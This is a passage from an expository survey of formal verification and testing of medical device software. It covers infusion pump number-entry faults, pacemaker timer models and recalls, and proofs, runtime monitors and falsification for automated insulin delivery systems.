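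Masci and colleagues point out that no single design feature caused these problems. Limiting large numbers to whole units is sensible, and so is ignoring a key that has no function. If the manufacturer's specification contained both rules, the code may have met it. The researchers found the fault because they started from what a user needs to know.

The proof covered only part of the pump's code, and the researchers lacked the design documents and the library code that the pump's code called. These gaps would be a serious weakness if the researchers had claimed that the pump was safe. They matter much less for the faults, because the researchers confirmed each one on the real device. When they tried the same keys on another manufacturer's pump, they found similar faults.

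The Omnipod insulin pump has also had a decimal-point fault. *Human-Computer Interaction and the Formal Certification and Assurance of Medical Devices* describes a wider survey by Curzon and colleagues, which included devices at a major hospital. They found more than 30 design problems with potentially serious clinical consequences in nine devices from six manufacturers, and the hospital asked them for a training video. The survey was informal and did not measure how often the problems harmed anyone. The researchers mostly tried key sequences that their earlier analyses had shown to be troublesome, so they needed no new proofs. Finding such a sequence may take a theorem prover, but any hospital can then try it on its own pumps.

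### Modes, confirmations and models built by hand

Some interface hazards come from confusion about which number the user is changing. In *Verification of User Interface Software*, Harrison, Masci and colleagues (2016) studied a commercial pump on which nurses raise and lower numbers with arrow keys. The same keys change the infusion rate, the volume or the time, depending on the pump's mode. The researchers used a model checker to determine whether the display always made the mode clear. Including the full range of numbers made the model too large, so they used PVS for number entry.

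They had no source code for this pump and built the model from manuals, simulations and the device. They tested the model by having the model checker produce sequences of actions, as the generic pump's developers did to plan their tests, and comparing these with the real pump's behaviour. This is a good way to find mistakes in a model, but it checks only the behaviours someone thinks of.

*Verification Templates for the Analysis of User Interface Software Design*, a related paper by Harrison, Masci and Campos, turns visibility, predictability and the ability to undo an action into general formulas that engineers can adapt to a particular device. A failed proof shows the conditions under which the interface breaks the rule.

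Translating the rule into a formula takes judgement. One of the FDA's draft requirements is that a pump must ask for confirmation before it clears its settings. Curzon and colleagues proved a set of such requirements for a prototype interface, but someone first had to define what counts as confirmation on that device. If a second press of the same key counts as confirmation, the proof succeeds, but a nurse who presses twice out of habit will erase the settings. The researchers therefore expect a manufacturer to argue separately that its definition is appropriate.

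### What blocking bad input can't catch

Masci and colleagues expect that fixing the faults they found would make pumps significantly safer, and cite work by Thimbleby and Paul Cairns on number-entry errors. The benefit depends on how many slips produce a malformed number. If a nurse means 99.1 and types 9.9.1, a pump that rejects the entry prevents an underdose. If the nurse types 991, the number is well formed and below 1,200, so a verified interface will accept it, display it correctly and use it. The same is true if a nurse types 100 instead of 10.

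A proof can therefore establish that an interface is predictable, meaning that it registers every key press or reports an error, and that the pump will use the number on the screen. It can't show whether the nurse meant to enter that number. Even a guarantee of that would not have prevented the Edmonton overdose, because the nurse did mean to type 28.8. To catch such an error, the pump has to compare the entry with a value that doesn't come from the same calculation, such as a dose limit or the original order. The correct rate, 1.2 mL per hour, was in the pharmacy's computer, but it could reach the pump only if a nurse picked it out from the label.

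## Pacemakers checked against a model heart

Unlike an infusion pump, which delivers what a nurse has programmed, a pacemaker checks at every heartbeat whether the heart needs help, and its pulses change the heartbeats it senses next. Jiang and Mangharam (2015), in *High-Confidence Medical Device Software Development*, call such devices closed-loop. They estimate that three million people have pacemakers, and that an implanted pacemaker or defibrillator runs 80,000 to 100,000 lines of code. The domain assumptions for a pacemaker are mostly about the heart, so researchers model both the heart and the device and check them together.

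### Five timers

Each heartbeat starts with an electrical signal near the top of the right atrium, one of the heart's two upper chambers. The atria contract and push blood into the lower chambers, the ventricles. The signal pauses at the atrioventricular (AV) node while the ventricles fill, then makes them contract and pump the blood out. With age or disease, the signal may come too rarely or fail to get through, making the heart beat too slowly. A dual-chamber pacemaker has one lead in the right atrium and one in the right ventricle. Each lead senses its chamber's beats and can pace the chamber, which means delivering a pulse that makes it beat.

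In 2007 Boston Scientific, a leading manufacturer, released the specification of a previous-generation pacemaker so that researchers could practise on a real design. The *PACEMAKER System Specification* is for academic use only, and the company does not guarantee that it is safe or fit for any purpose. The Software Quality Research Laboratory (SQRL) at McMaster University in Canada ran a public challenge based on it. According to SQRL's *Pacemaker Formal Methods Challenge*, participants could submit anything from a formal statement of the requirements to complete software for specified hardware. The organisers also planned a mock licensing process to compare the entries as a regulator might.

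Researchers modelled the design in several formal notations. In 2012, Jiang, Pajic and colleagues published *Modeling and Verification of a Dual Chamber Implantable Pacemaker*. They used timed automata and the model checker UPPAAL, as the generic infusion pump's developers had. They modelled the most common mode, in which the device senses and paces both chambers, using five timers set to values typical of clinical use.

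| Timer | Length (ms) | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lower rate interval | 1,000 | Allow no longer gap between ventricular beats; if the atria are silent for 850 ms after one, pace them |
| AV interval | 150 | If no ventricular beat follows an atrial beat within this time, pace the ventricles |
| Upper rate interval | 400 | Never pace the ventricles sooner than this after a ventricular beat; delay the pulse if necessary |
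| Atrial refractory period | 100 | Do not respond to atrial signals this soon after a ventricular beat, and do not even record them for the first 50 ms |
| Ventricular refractory period | 150 | Ignore ventricular signals this soon after a ventricular beat |

### Two properties that hold for any heart

The team first assumed as little as possible about the patient. Their random heart model has one automaton for the atria and one for the ventricles, and each can beat at any moment or not at all. Real hearts are far more regular, but the random heart can produce any sequence of signals that a real heart could send to the leads.

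They then checked two properties. One is that the gap between ventricular beats never exceeds 1,000 ms, which keeps the heart at 60 beats per minute or more. The other is that the pacemaker never paces the ventricles less than 400 ms after a ventricular beat, so it cannot drive them faster than 150 beats per minute. In UPPAAL's notation, the second property is

`A[] (PURI_test.interval imply PURI_test.t >= TURI)`

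PURI_test is an extra automaton that works as a stopwatch. It restarts at every ventricular beat and enters the state "interval" when the pacemaker next paces the ventricles. The variable t is the stopwatch's reading, and TURI is 400 ms.

UPPAAL confirmed both properties. The lower limit is easy to check by hand. If the atria stay silent after a ventricular beat, the pacemaker paces them at 850 ms and the ventricles 150 ms later, at exactly 1,000 ms. If an atrial beat comes sooner, the pacemaker paces the ventricles 150 ms after that beat or 400 ms after the ventricular beat, whichever is later. Both times are within the limit.

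This is a strong result because it does not depend on how the patient's heart behaves. In a later paper the team extended it to all combinations of timer settings. However, the model assumes that every signal the pacemaker senses is a heartbeat and that every pulse makes the heart beat. If a lead comes loose from the heart wall, the pulse may have no effect, but the model still counts a beat. Jiang and Mangharam studied loose leads and false signals by simulation rather than proof.

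### A fast heartbeat that breaks no rule

In some people the AV node can also carry signals backwards, from the ventricles to the atria. Suppose such a person is resting and the ventricles beat early on their own. The signal travels back and makes the atria beat, say 200 ms later. The pacemaker cannot detect that the ventricles triggered this atrial beat.

| Time (ms) | What happens | Why the pacemaker acts as it does |
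|---|---|---|
| 0 | The ventricles beat early | The pacemaker senses the beat and restarts its timers |
| 200 | The backward signal makes the atria beat | The 100 ms refractory period is over, so the AV timer starts |
| 350 | The AV timer runs out | Only 350 ms have passed since the last ventricular beat, so the pacemaker delays its pulse |
| 400 | The pacemaker paces the ventricles | The upper rate interval now allows it |
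| 600 | The new backward signal makes the atria beat | The AV timer starts again |
| 800 | The pacemaker paces the ventricles | The upper rate interval allows it again |

The cycle repeats every 400 ms, so the heart beats 150 times a minute even when the person is at rest. If the backward signal is slower, taking 350 ms, the cycle takes 500 ms and the heart beats 120 times a minute. Cardiologists call this endless-loop tachycardia (tachycardia is an abnormally fast heartbeat). Every timer works as specified, and both verified properties hold throughout.

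Ordinary bench testing would not reveal the loop, which appears only if the pacemaker's pulse affects its next input, as it does in a patient. On the bench, a pacemaker passes if it produces a ventricular pulse at the right moment after an atrial signal. Jiang and Mangharam write that manufacturers' original hazard analysis missed endless-loop tachycardia, and that doctors identified it only after pacemakers with this fault were on the market. By 2007, Boston Scientific was warning in its specification that dual-chamber pacing might be unsuitable for patients whose slow backward conduction causes a tachycardia that reprogramming cannot control.

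The loop violates neither property, so the model checker did not find it either. Jiang and colleagues knew about it from the medical literature and searched for it. They limited the heart model to healthy rates and checked whether ventricular pulses and atrial beats could alternate forever at the upper rate limit. UPPAAL found no such run, because the atria and ventricles in their model beat independently and no signal could travel from the ventricles back to the atria. When they added a component that conducts signals in both directions, the tool found the loop.

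### Adding the corrections

Commercial pacemakers have an algorithm to break the loop. Boston Scientific's version looks for ventricular pacing at the upper rate limit, with an atrial beat following each pulse after a nearly constant delay. If the delay stays within 32 ms of the first one for 16 beats in a row, about 6.4 seconds in the example, the pacemaker lengthens the atrial refractory period to 500 ms for one beat. The next backward signal arrives after 200 ms, so the pacemaker does not respond to it and the loop ends. The extension lasts only one beat because a permanent 500 ms period would stop the pacemaker from following the atria above about 92 beats per minute, a rate that a person can exceed on a brisk walk.

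The team added this correction and repeated every check. Both basic properties still held, and the endless loop no longer occurred in the model. But UPPAAL cannot store an earlier clock reading to compare with a later one, so they checked a simplified algorithm. It acts after eight beats and tests whether the delay lies in the range built into the heart model. The proof therefore doesn't cover the company's method of comparing delays, which is meant to work for patients with different delays.

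A second correction is for patients whose atria beat much too fast. The AV node normally blocks most of these beats, so the ventricles keep a reasonable pace. A dual-chamber pacemaker bypasses that protection, because it follows each atrial beat it accepts with a ventricular pulse. Boston Scientific's pacemakers therefore switch to a mode that paces only the ventricles and ignores the atrial rate. The device counts up for every atrial interval shorter than 350 ms and down for every longer one. When the count reaches eight, it waits for eight more ventricular beats to confirm the diagnosis before switching.

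With this feature added, the lower rate property failed. For example, if the last ventricular beat was at time 0, the pacemaker in its ventricle-only mode is due to pace at 1,000 ms. An atrial beat at 900 ms brings the count to zero and returns the device to dual-chamber mode. The AV timer then starts at 900 ms, so the next ventricular pulse comes at 1,050 ms. A later atrial beat can stretch the gap to almost 1,150 ms, or 52 beats per minute. The added feature had broken a property that the team had already verified, although one slightly late beat would hardly matter to a patient.

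The mode switch could also fail to activate. Suppose the atria beat every 200 ms, at 10, 210, 410 and 610 ms, while the pacemaker paces the ventricles at 0 and 400 ms. The atrial beats at 10 and 410 ms fall in the 50 ms after a ventricular pulse, when the pacemaker records nothing. It senses only the beats at 210 and 610 ms, measures an interval of 400 ms, and counts it as slow. It therefore never switches and keeps pacing the ventricles at 150 beats per minute. Jiang and colleagues found this kind of failure in a counterexample after restricting the heart model to atrial rates at which the switch should always have happened.

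These faults are in a model built from Boston Scientific's published descriptions. The team doesn't report testing the failing sequences on a real pacemaker, so the devices on sale may handle them correctly.

### How detailed should the heart be?

The search for the endless loop shows why it is hard to choose a heart model. If the model is very loose, the tool returns counterexamples that no patient could produce, such as a heart that beats 300 times in one minute and stops in the next. Physiological rules exclude these impossible hearts but can also exclude those of real patients. When the team restricted the random heart to healthy rates without adding backward conduction, they excluded the patients at risk.

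Jiang, Pajic and colleagues, in *Closed-loop Verification of Medical Devices with Model Abstraction and Refinement*, use a series of five heart models. The most detailed, H0, represents the electrical behaviour of small pieces of heart tissue. Each later model leaves out some detail, and the loosest, H4, can send any signals at any time. The team proved that each model allows every behaviour the more detailed ones allow. A property that holds in every run with H4 therefore also holds with H3, H2, H1 and H0. This reasoning works only for properties of every run. A dangerous run that the tool finds in H4 may be impossible in a more detailed model.

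The check starts with H4 and ends there if the property holds. If it fails, someone examines whether a real heart and pacemaker could behave as the counterexample does. The team repeats the check with a more detailed heart model if they could not, or if the counterexample is realistic but combines different conditions, such as a dangerous loop and a harmless fast rhythm. They report a possible bug only when a realistic counterexample shows the condition they were looking for and no other. The group's laboratory, mLAB, recommends H4 for properties that must hold unconditionally, H3 where conduction between atria and ventricles matters, and H2 where the AV node's blocking of fast signals matters.

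At each step, engineers must judge whether a counterexample is physiologically possible. If they wrongly dismiss one, the next model will exclude it and the proof may succeed. The formal model of the Therac-25 failed in this way when it assumed that an operator never corrects a typing mistake. A cardiologist's advice would reduce the risk, but the manufacturers' own experts did not know about the endless loop before patients had it.

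### From "never" to "how often"

In *Quantitative Verification of Implantable Cardiac Pacemakers*, Chen, Diciolla and colleagues argued that the random heart model was too simple because it allows extremely irregular beating. The Oxford team kept the 2012 pacemaker model but replaced the heart model with equations that generate realistic electrocardiograms, the traces of the heart's electrical activity. They ran the two models together in steps of 2 ms.

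In one simulated minute, the pacemaker raised a slow heart from 43 beats to 69. It never paced a normal heart, which beat 86 times, or a fast one, which beat 193 times. A pacemaker can only add beats, so it cannot slow a fast heart. The team also showed that a pacemaker with too short a waiting time could make a healthy heart race.

Next they let the heart change at random between normal, slow and fast rhythms. They called a run good if it had 60 to 100 beats in every minute. The pacemaker raised the probability of a good run from 0.324 to 0.632 over three periods, and from 0.172 to 0.464 over nine.

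These numbers follow almost entirely from the team's assumptions about the patient. They assumed a 40% chance that the heart starts out normal, 30% that it starts slow and 30% that it starts fast. In each later period it is normal with probability 0.9, and slow or fast with probability 0.05 each. Without a pacemaker, all three periods must be normal, so the probability is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324. With one, each period can be normal or slow, so the probability is 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.632. The computer analysis added the finding that the pacemaker corrects slow periods and leaves fast ones alone. To estimate outcomes for actual patients, the team would need switching probabilities from patient records, which they say their method could use.

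The method also allows for imperfect sensing, which the 2012 proof did not. Chen and colleagues added electrical noise to the signal so that the pacemaker missed some beats. The more beats it missed, the more often it paced a healthy heart into tachycardia. Such an analysis can help a designer choose between two sensing thresholds, but it gives a probability for one kind of heart and cannot show that no patient is at risk. The computing time also grows quickly, from 27 seconds for three periods to almost 17 hours for nine, because the number of possible histories grows from 27 to 19,683.

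### Medtronic: a pause that only a heartbeat could end

In January 2019 Medtronic recalled 156,957 dual-chamber pacemakers, distributed since March 2017 under names including Adapta, Versa and Sensia, because a fault could stop them from pacing. According to Medtronic's (2019) letter to doctors, the error required a rare combination of events while the pacemaker was processing an atrial beat. The device then paced neither chamber, and could not respond to a magnet or to the equipment doctors use to reprogram it, until it sensed a natural ventricular beat. The patients who depended most on pacing were therefore the least able to end the pause, because their ventricles might not beat without it.

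Medtronic estimated that a device in an affected mode had a 2.8% chance each month of a pause lasting 1.5 seconds or more, or about 29% over a year if the months are independent. Most pauses probably passed unnoticed because the heart soon beat on its own. In January 2019 the company knew of four episodes in two patients and no deaths. The May 2023 update to Medtronic's *Dual Chamber IPG Circuit Error* (2019) lists 38 confirmed events worldwide.

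The FDA made this a Class I recall. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Medtronic, Inc. recalls Dual Chamber Implantable Pulse Generators (IPGs)* (2019) calls the fault a software error, but Medtronic traces it to a design change in an integrated circuit. A software update in September 2019 made the pacing cycle reset itself if the error occurs, though the patient may still lose a single beat.

This failure violates the lower rate property of 2012, since a pause of 1.5 seconds is longer than the 1,000 ms allowed. Jiang and colleagues verified one of the affected modes, but their proof could not have caught the fault, because the fault was in a circuit and the timers in their model never stop. The circuit belongs to the trusted base of any proof about the timers. Model checking the circuit itself might have found the fault if it was an error in the circuit's logic. The wording of the property would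 also matter, because a formula that constrains the stopwatch only when the next beat arrives would miss the worst case, in which no beat comes.

### Accolade: a fallback that could fail to pace

Boston Scientific's Accolade pacemakers have a fallback called Safety Mode for critical component failures. If battery trouble makes the pacemaker restart three times within 48 hours, it enters this mode permanently, and a surgeon has to replace the device. In some devices, a manufacturing problem with the battery's cathode, one of its two electrodes, left the system short of power. The FDA's *Pacemaker Recall* notice says this made Safety Mode more likely during operations that use a lot of power, such as sending data by radio. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA and Boston Scientific issue urgent alert about pacemaker failures* reports that most of the devices that entered the mode did so during check-ups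 in a clinic or hospital.

Safety Mode has only unipolar sensing and pacing, which use the pacemaker's metal case as the second electrode. Unipolar sensing can pick up signals from the chest muscles as well as the heart. If the pacemaker mistakes the muscle signals for heartbeats, it withholds its pulses. The FDA warned that interrupted pacing in Safety Mode could cause fainting, serious injury or death. The first two people reported to have died both depended on their pacemakers.

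The recall began in December 2024, and the FDA classified it as Class I in February 2025. MedTech Dive (2025) reported about 203,000 affected devices, 832 injuries and two deaths. Recalls later in 2025 covered more than a million pacemakers, according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA details Class I recalls for more than 1 million pacemakers*. The FDA's *Pacemaker Correction* notice lists four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries as of 18 March 2026, but not how many of the injuries were early replacement operations.

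The 2012 properties did not cover this failure, because the model has no battery, restarts or fallback mode. The company's 2007 specification does list a state for restarts, so a more complete model could have included one. But even then, the lower rate property would not have detected the danger, because its stopwatch resets whenever the device senses what it classifies as a ventricular beat. If the pacemaker mistakes chest muscle signals for beats every 800 ms, it does not pace and the property holds, although the heart may have stopped. To detect this, a property would have to refer to what the heart does, and the heart model would need to include false signals.

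A proof that the device enters Safety Mode after three restarts would also have succeeded, since the designers intended that behavior. Their rule assumed that repeated restarts mean a serious failure, in which limited pacing is better than none. If the battery voltage only dips briefly while the device sends data, permanently losing normal pacing can be worse than the dip. When the neutron therapy machine's software crashed in Seattle, the hardware kept the machine safe, and a beam that stays off harms nobody. A pacemaker can't safely switch off in a patient who depends on it, so its fallback mode needs as much checking as its normal mode.

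Boston Scientific's first software repair, in August 2025, was meant to turn off the pacemaker's wireless link when the battery deteriorated, so that Safety Mode would not begin while patients were away from the clinic. The FDA reports that the repair did not always fully disable the link, because a radio signal could still reactivate it. A nearby magnet could also make the device misread its battery test and turn off the link unnecessarily. The company released a second update in March 2026 to correct both faults.

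A model checker is well suited to the first of these faults. An engineer could specify that the link stays off after the battery passes the limit, and the tool would check every way the radio can wake in the model. It could not show whether the battery test measures the battery correctly. Boston Scientific is developing another update to improve that test, and the FDA warns that a check-up with a handheld wand can still trigger Safety Mode in some patients.

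## Automated insulin delivery and proofs that rest on a sensor

An automated insulin pump also forms a loop with the patient's body, but a much slower one than a pacemaker's. People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin, the hormone that lets tissues absorb glucose from the blood. A sensor under the skin estimates their glucose about every five minutes, an algorithm on the pump or a phone chooses a dose, and the pump delivers it under the skin. The usual target range is 70 to 180 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood (mg/dL). Glucose that stays above this range damages the kidneys, eyes and blood vessels over years. Glucose below 70 can cause a seizure, loss of consciousness or death within hours.

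Insulin starts to act about 20 minutes after delivery, peaks at around 90 minutes and persists for four to six hours (Sankaranarayanan, Kumar and colleagues, 2017, *Model-based falsification of an artificial pancreas control system*). The pump can stop, but it cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. Some experimental systems also deliver glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose; without it, a person with too much insulin has to eat sugar.

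The current glucose reading is a poor guide to safety because insulin already in the body can keep lowering glucose. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose by 40 mg/dL, and three units are still active. A reading of 150 looks fine, but the active insulin can lower it by 120, to 30, unless food or the liver supplies more glucose. An engineer could easily prove that the pump stops whenever the sensor reads below 70, but by then the harmful dose may have been in the body for two hours.

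### Limits on a learned dosing model

GlucOS is an iPhone app for insulin delivery, built and partly verified at the University of California, Davis. Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues described an early version in *GlucOS* (2024) and revised the paper in October 2025. They wanted people to be able to use any dosing algorithm, including a neural network that nobody can fully check, without risking a fatal overdose.

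GlucOS is designed to keep the code that must be correct as small as possible. Its 5,100-line core, the BioKernel, communicates with the sensor and pump and has final control over every dose. The code that limits doses has 25 lines, compared with 1,192 lines, 63 inputs and settings, and 90 branches in the main dosing function of OpenAPS, a widely used open-source system.

Every five minutes, two algorithms each propose a delivery rate for the next half hour. One is a neural network designed to anticipate meals. The other is a simple controller that responds only to measured glucose and insulin already given. The core calculates the net difference between the insulin the network has given over the past three hours and what the simple controller would have given. It limits any excess to three hours' worth of background insulin, the amount the body needs even without food.

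For example, if someone needs one unit of background insulin per hour, the network may run three units ahead. If it is already 2.5 units ahead and tries to deliver one more, the core allows half a unit. The reasoning is that food determines how much insulin someone needs, so over a long enough period correct algorithms give about the same total and differ mainly in timing. If the network predicts a meal that never comes, the body's glucose production should use up the extra insulin over the next three hours.

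This clamp limits the dose rather than the patient's glucose. The extra insulin may act before the body has produced enough glucose to match it, and Venugopalan and colleagues concede that a wrong prediction could cause low glucose in the worst case. The limit also depends on the background rate set in the app. If that rate is twice what the person needs, the network can run six units ahead instead of three.

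They tested the clamp on 21 simulated patients by multiplying the network's doses by ten. Without the clamp, the patients spent no time in the target range, and the overdoses would probably have killed them. With the clamp, they spent 78% of the time in range. When the network's doses were not altered, the clamp reduced time in range only from 88% to 87%, compared with 82% for the simple controller alone.

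These results show that the clamp can contain a grossly faulty model, but time in range is the wrong measure for an overdose. In 2024 the team stated a goal of keeping time below 70 mg/dL under 4%. In the overdose test the patients spent 22% of the time out of range, and the paper does not report how much of that was below 70. Venugopalan and colleagues call their simulator FDA-approved, but they cite simglucose. *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (Screven, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with their paper, describes simglucose as an open-source implementation, distinct from the commercial simulator that the FDA accepts.

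### Nine bugs, mostly in the settings

The team used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in deductive verifier, to check eight functions that calculate or limit insulin doses. They proved 31 invariants. For example, the delivery rate is never negative, small automatic doses are at least 4.2 minutes apart, and the background rate falls to zero if current or predicted glucose reaches a shut-off level.

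The app is written in Swift, and no tool translates between Swift and Dafny. The team therefore translated the code into Dafny by hand, line by line, keeping the same names, and carried corrections back the same way. They compared the two versions by running unit tests on both. The hand translation is part of the trusted base, and unit tests are a weaker check on it than the 20 million random programs that the Seattle team used to test its understanding of EPICS.

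The work exposed nine bugs, seven of which involved delivery commands with invalid values. A user could enter a negative dose, or give a background rate the same start and end time, which made the program divide by zero. Another function could set a dose to end before it began. The nine also included two places that lacked error handling and a calculation whose contract was too weak.

The GlucOS team expected to find most bugs in the core algorithms but found none there, presumably because programmers had given those algorithms the most attention. Verifying only the core algorithms would have missed most of the bugs the project found. The Therac-25's fault at Tyler was also outside that machine's core algorithms, in the code that handled an operator's edits.

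### A variable for the patient's true glucose

A proof about the patient has to refer to the patient's true glucose, which no program can read. Dafny offers a way to do this through ghost variables, which exist only in the proof and disappear from the running program. The team used ghost variables for the true glucose level and the insulin actually delivered, and assumed limits on the difference between these and the recorded values:

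0.9 × true glucose ≤ sensor reading ≤ 1.1 × true glucose

The corresponding limit for the pump is 1%. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the team wrote a domain assumption into the proof, where readers can see and object to it. Many proofs about medical devices treat the sensor reading as the patient's actual condition.

An endocrinologist might well object to assuming a maximum sensor error. Manufacturers usually describe a sensor's accuracy by its average error, or by the share of readings within some percentage of a laboratory value, and neither figure is a maximum. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also list failures unrelated to ordinary noise, such as calibration errors, lost signals and pressure on the sensor, which weakens its signal. If someone rolls onto the sensor at night and a true glucose level of 120 mg/dL reads as 80, the reading is a third too low and the theorem no longer applies.

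### Checking the assumptions while the pump runs

The controller also assumes that it knows how strongly insulin lowers this person's glucose. That changes during exercise, when muscles absorb glucose without needing insulin, or if the pump's tube enters a vein. GlucOS therefore includes a runtime monitor, a program that checks during use whether a condition still holds. The team calls the condition a biological invariant:

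calculated change in glucose − actual change in glucose ≤ 30 mg/dL

Suppose the recorded doses should have lowered glucose by 10 mg/dL, but it fell by 45. The unexplained fall is 35 mg/dL, so the core stops insulin delivery. If the condition holds again within two hours, delivery resumes. Otherwise, the app alerts the user and switches to manual dosing. The 2024 version allowed an unexplained fall of 30 mg/dL per hour, but the 2025 version allows the same fall in 30 minutes.

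The monitor, like everything else in the loop, has only sensor readings to work with. To allow for 10% errors, the program compares the calculated change with

0.9 × later reading − 1.1 × earlier reading + 30

If the reading stays at 100, this comes to 10, so the sensor allowance uses up two thirds of the margin. At a steady 160 it comes to −2, and the check fails unless the doses were expected to lower glucose by at least 2 mg/dL. A pass means that the true glucose obeyed the limit, provided the sensor and pump stayed within their error bounds, but a failure can be a false alarm. Venugopalan and colleagues say at one point that a failed check implies a broken invariant, but a steady reading of 160 is a counterexample.

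Over 90 days in 2024, the monitor reported violations 9.0% of the time for one user, about 1,600 in all. If each stopped delivery for five minutes, together they kept the pump off for about an hour and a half a day. Forty-nine episodes lasted half an hour or more, and the longest lasted 65 minutes, so none reached the two-hour limit. The team examined one week in detail and attributed all five episodes that week to exercise.

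The 9.0% is hard to interpret. Both versions of the paper report it for the same 90 days but give different limits, so it is unclear which limit produced it. The loop is also meant to run 288 times a day, so 1,600 violations would be about 6% of the runs scheduled over that period. The monitor does trigger in ordinary life, and exercise is a plausible cause. But the team had no independent blood measurements to separate true alarms from false ones, and they did not test the monitor in simulation because existing simulators do not model changes in physiology.

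### One closed-loop user

Seven people used GlucOS, but only one, whom the paper calls Bob, let it control a pump. UC Davis Health (2025) identifies Bob as Sam King, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper. King began with the simple controller in November 2023, and his glucose was in range 96.3% of the time. In the first week with the neural network, this rose to 97.2%, and time below 70 mg/dL fell from 0.67% to zero.

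An increase of 0.9 percentage points is an hour and a half over a week, which one different meal could explain. King was also already managing exceptionally well before the change. For 27% of that week, the core used the simple controller's command because the network had reached its limit. By July 2025, King had replaced the network with a rule-based algorithm similar to OpenAPS's, for reasons not given in the later paper.

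The other six users were students who received only the app's warnings of low glucose, for two months. The app generates these warnings by fitting a straight line to the last 20 minutes of readings and extending it 15 minutes ahead. The students' time below 70 fell from 2.7% to 1.6%, and it fell for every student. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking part in a study. Because the app never controlled the students' insulin, their results provide no evidence about the clamp, the monitor or the dosing proofs.

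This is reasonable evidence that a partly verified controller can run on an ordinary phone for long periods. King's app completed 96.5% of its scheduled runs. But this evidence can't show how often GlucOS would harm less expert users, children, or people whose insulin needs change quickly.

### A theorem that glucose stays in range

The GlucOS proofs do not predict future glucose levels. *Glycemic Safety Tube* (Singh, Basu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a different controller keeps glucose between chosen limits forever and never exceeds the pump's maximum rate, even if the patient eats without telling the controller.

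The theorem's conditions are demanding. The controller does not need exact values for the patient's physiological parameters, but each must lie within a known range. Meals must add glucose no faster than a known maximum, and errors in the estimates of glucose and insulin must stay within fixed bounds. These ranges and the controller's settings must also satisfy a set of inequalities. One applies at the lower glucose limit, where the controller has cut its demand for insulin to zero. There, the body's own tendency to raise glucose must outweigh the insulin still acting. The theorem therefore assumes that the leftover insulin is too small to push glucose below the limit, since the controller cannot withdraw insulin already delivered.

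Two of the assumptions would often fail in practice. The proof sets the error bounds at three standard deviations and treats them as absolute. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, about one in 370 would fall outside the bounds, or roughly five a week with a reading every five minutes. The model also lets outside disturbances add glucose but never remove it, so it has no separate term for exercise, which caused every violation that the GlucOS team examined in King's week of data.

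### Searching for a bad night

Engineers can also try to break a controller. In falsification, a program simulates the device and patient together and searches for inputs that violate a stated property. Cameron, Fainekos and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a Verified Artificial Pancreas*, use the property

G<sub>[100,700]</sub>(glucose ≥ 70)

G means "at every moment", as in the Therac-25 property, but here it applies only from minute 100 to minute 700 of a night that begins at 7 pm.

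The researchers connected a simple overnight controller to a patient model with ten variables. A tool called S-TaLiRo chose when the patient ate dinner and a snack, how large the meals were, and how much insulin the patient took for them. It also chose an error of up to 20 mg/dL, in either direction, for each sensor reading, taken every five minutes. In total it chose about 130 numbers, 125 of them sensor errors. Even if each sensor error could take only its two extreme values, there would be about 4 × 10<sup>37</sup> combinations, too many to simulate.

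S-TaLiRo therefore uses each run to choose the next. It gives every run a robustness score, which measures how far the run is from violating the property. For this property, the score is the lowest glucose in the period minus 70. A night that dips to 82 scores 12, and a night that dips to 64 scores −6, which is a violation. An optimisation routine then looks for inputs with lower scores. It may find a specific night that violates the property, much like a model checker's counterexample. If it finds none, the property remains unproved, but the worst night it found shows the designer how close the controller came to violating it.

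Sankaranarayanan and colleagues applied the method to an overnight controller that was then in clinical trials. They ran the controller's own code, about 900 lines, so the result did not depend on a hand-made model of the software. The controller predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead, turns the pump off if the prediction is 80 or lower, and can add insulin if it is 150 or higher. An earlier prototype had done well in trials, including one with 45 patients. The team wrote ten properties and found violations of eight.

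A poster from the same research project, *Synergy In Silico Functional Verification of Artificial Pancreas Control Algorithms*, shows insulin delivery resuming while glucose was low and stopping while it was high. The controller's published rules allow delivery to resume during a low. Once the pump has been off for a total of 180 minutes, it returns to normal delivery whatever the prediction, presumably to keep the patient from going too long without insulin. A proof that the code follows this rule would succeed, but the patient could still receive insulin during a low. Falsification exposes the conflict because it tests a property of the patient's glucose.

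The search picks the most harmful sensor errors it can find, and real errors may rarely line up that way, so eight violations out of ten do not mean that the controller was dangerous on most nights. The team proposed changes to the controller and listed estimating the likelihood of each violation as future work. The patient model left out exercise, so the search could also have missed dangerous nights.

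Random sampling gives a better idea of how likely a failure is. *SENTIL* (2026) checked a model of an insulin pump over 1,000 simulated days in 4.3 minutes, varying six characteristics of the patient and the sensor noise. Even if a property held on all 1,000 days, the 95% confidence limit would still allow failures on up to 0.3% of days, or about one day a year for each patient. The result also depends on the assumed noise, which had a standard deviation of at most 2 mg/dL. Cameron and colleagues allowed errors ten times that size.

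A requirement that glucose never fall below 70 mg/dL is also stricter than medical practice, which accepts up to 4% of the time below that level. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) introduces formulas about the total time spent in a range, and its tool checks these formulas over periods of three or six hours while an artificial pancreas runs.

Full proofs for these controllers remain rare. Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2017) studied a simpler controller that switches between preset infusion rates in *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model*. In *A Survey on the Verification and Validation of Artificial Pancreas Software Systems*, Nazzal, Alalfi and Cordy reviewed 20 papers from a search on artificial pancreas security, only one of which used formal methods.

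### When users have adapted to a bug

Correctly fixing a bug can make an insulin pump less safe. People adjust their settings over weeks until their glucose looks right, so the settings compensate for any bug in the algorithm. If a programmer fixes the bug and the user keeps the old settings, the pump may give too much insulin. This can happen even if the corrected program satisfies its specification, because the false assumption is that the settings are still right.

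Screven and colleagues rewrote the dosing algorithm of Trio, an open-source system that uses the OpenAPS algorithm. In doing so, they found eight bugs in the calculation of insulin on board, the amount of insulin still active in the body. The most important bug sometimes dropped a record of a change in the pump's delivery rate. In one case the missing record showed that the pump had stopped, so the original program counted background insulin that the patient had never received. It then miscalculated the patient's sensitivity to insulin and, in a simulation of the next 24 hours, gave an extra half unit.

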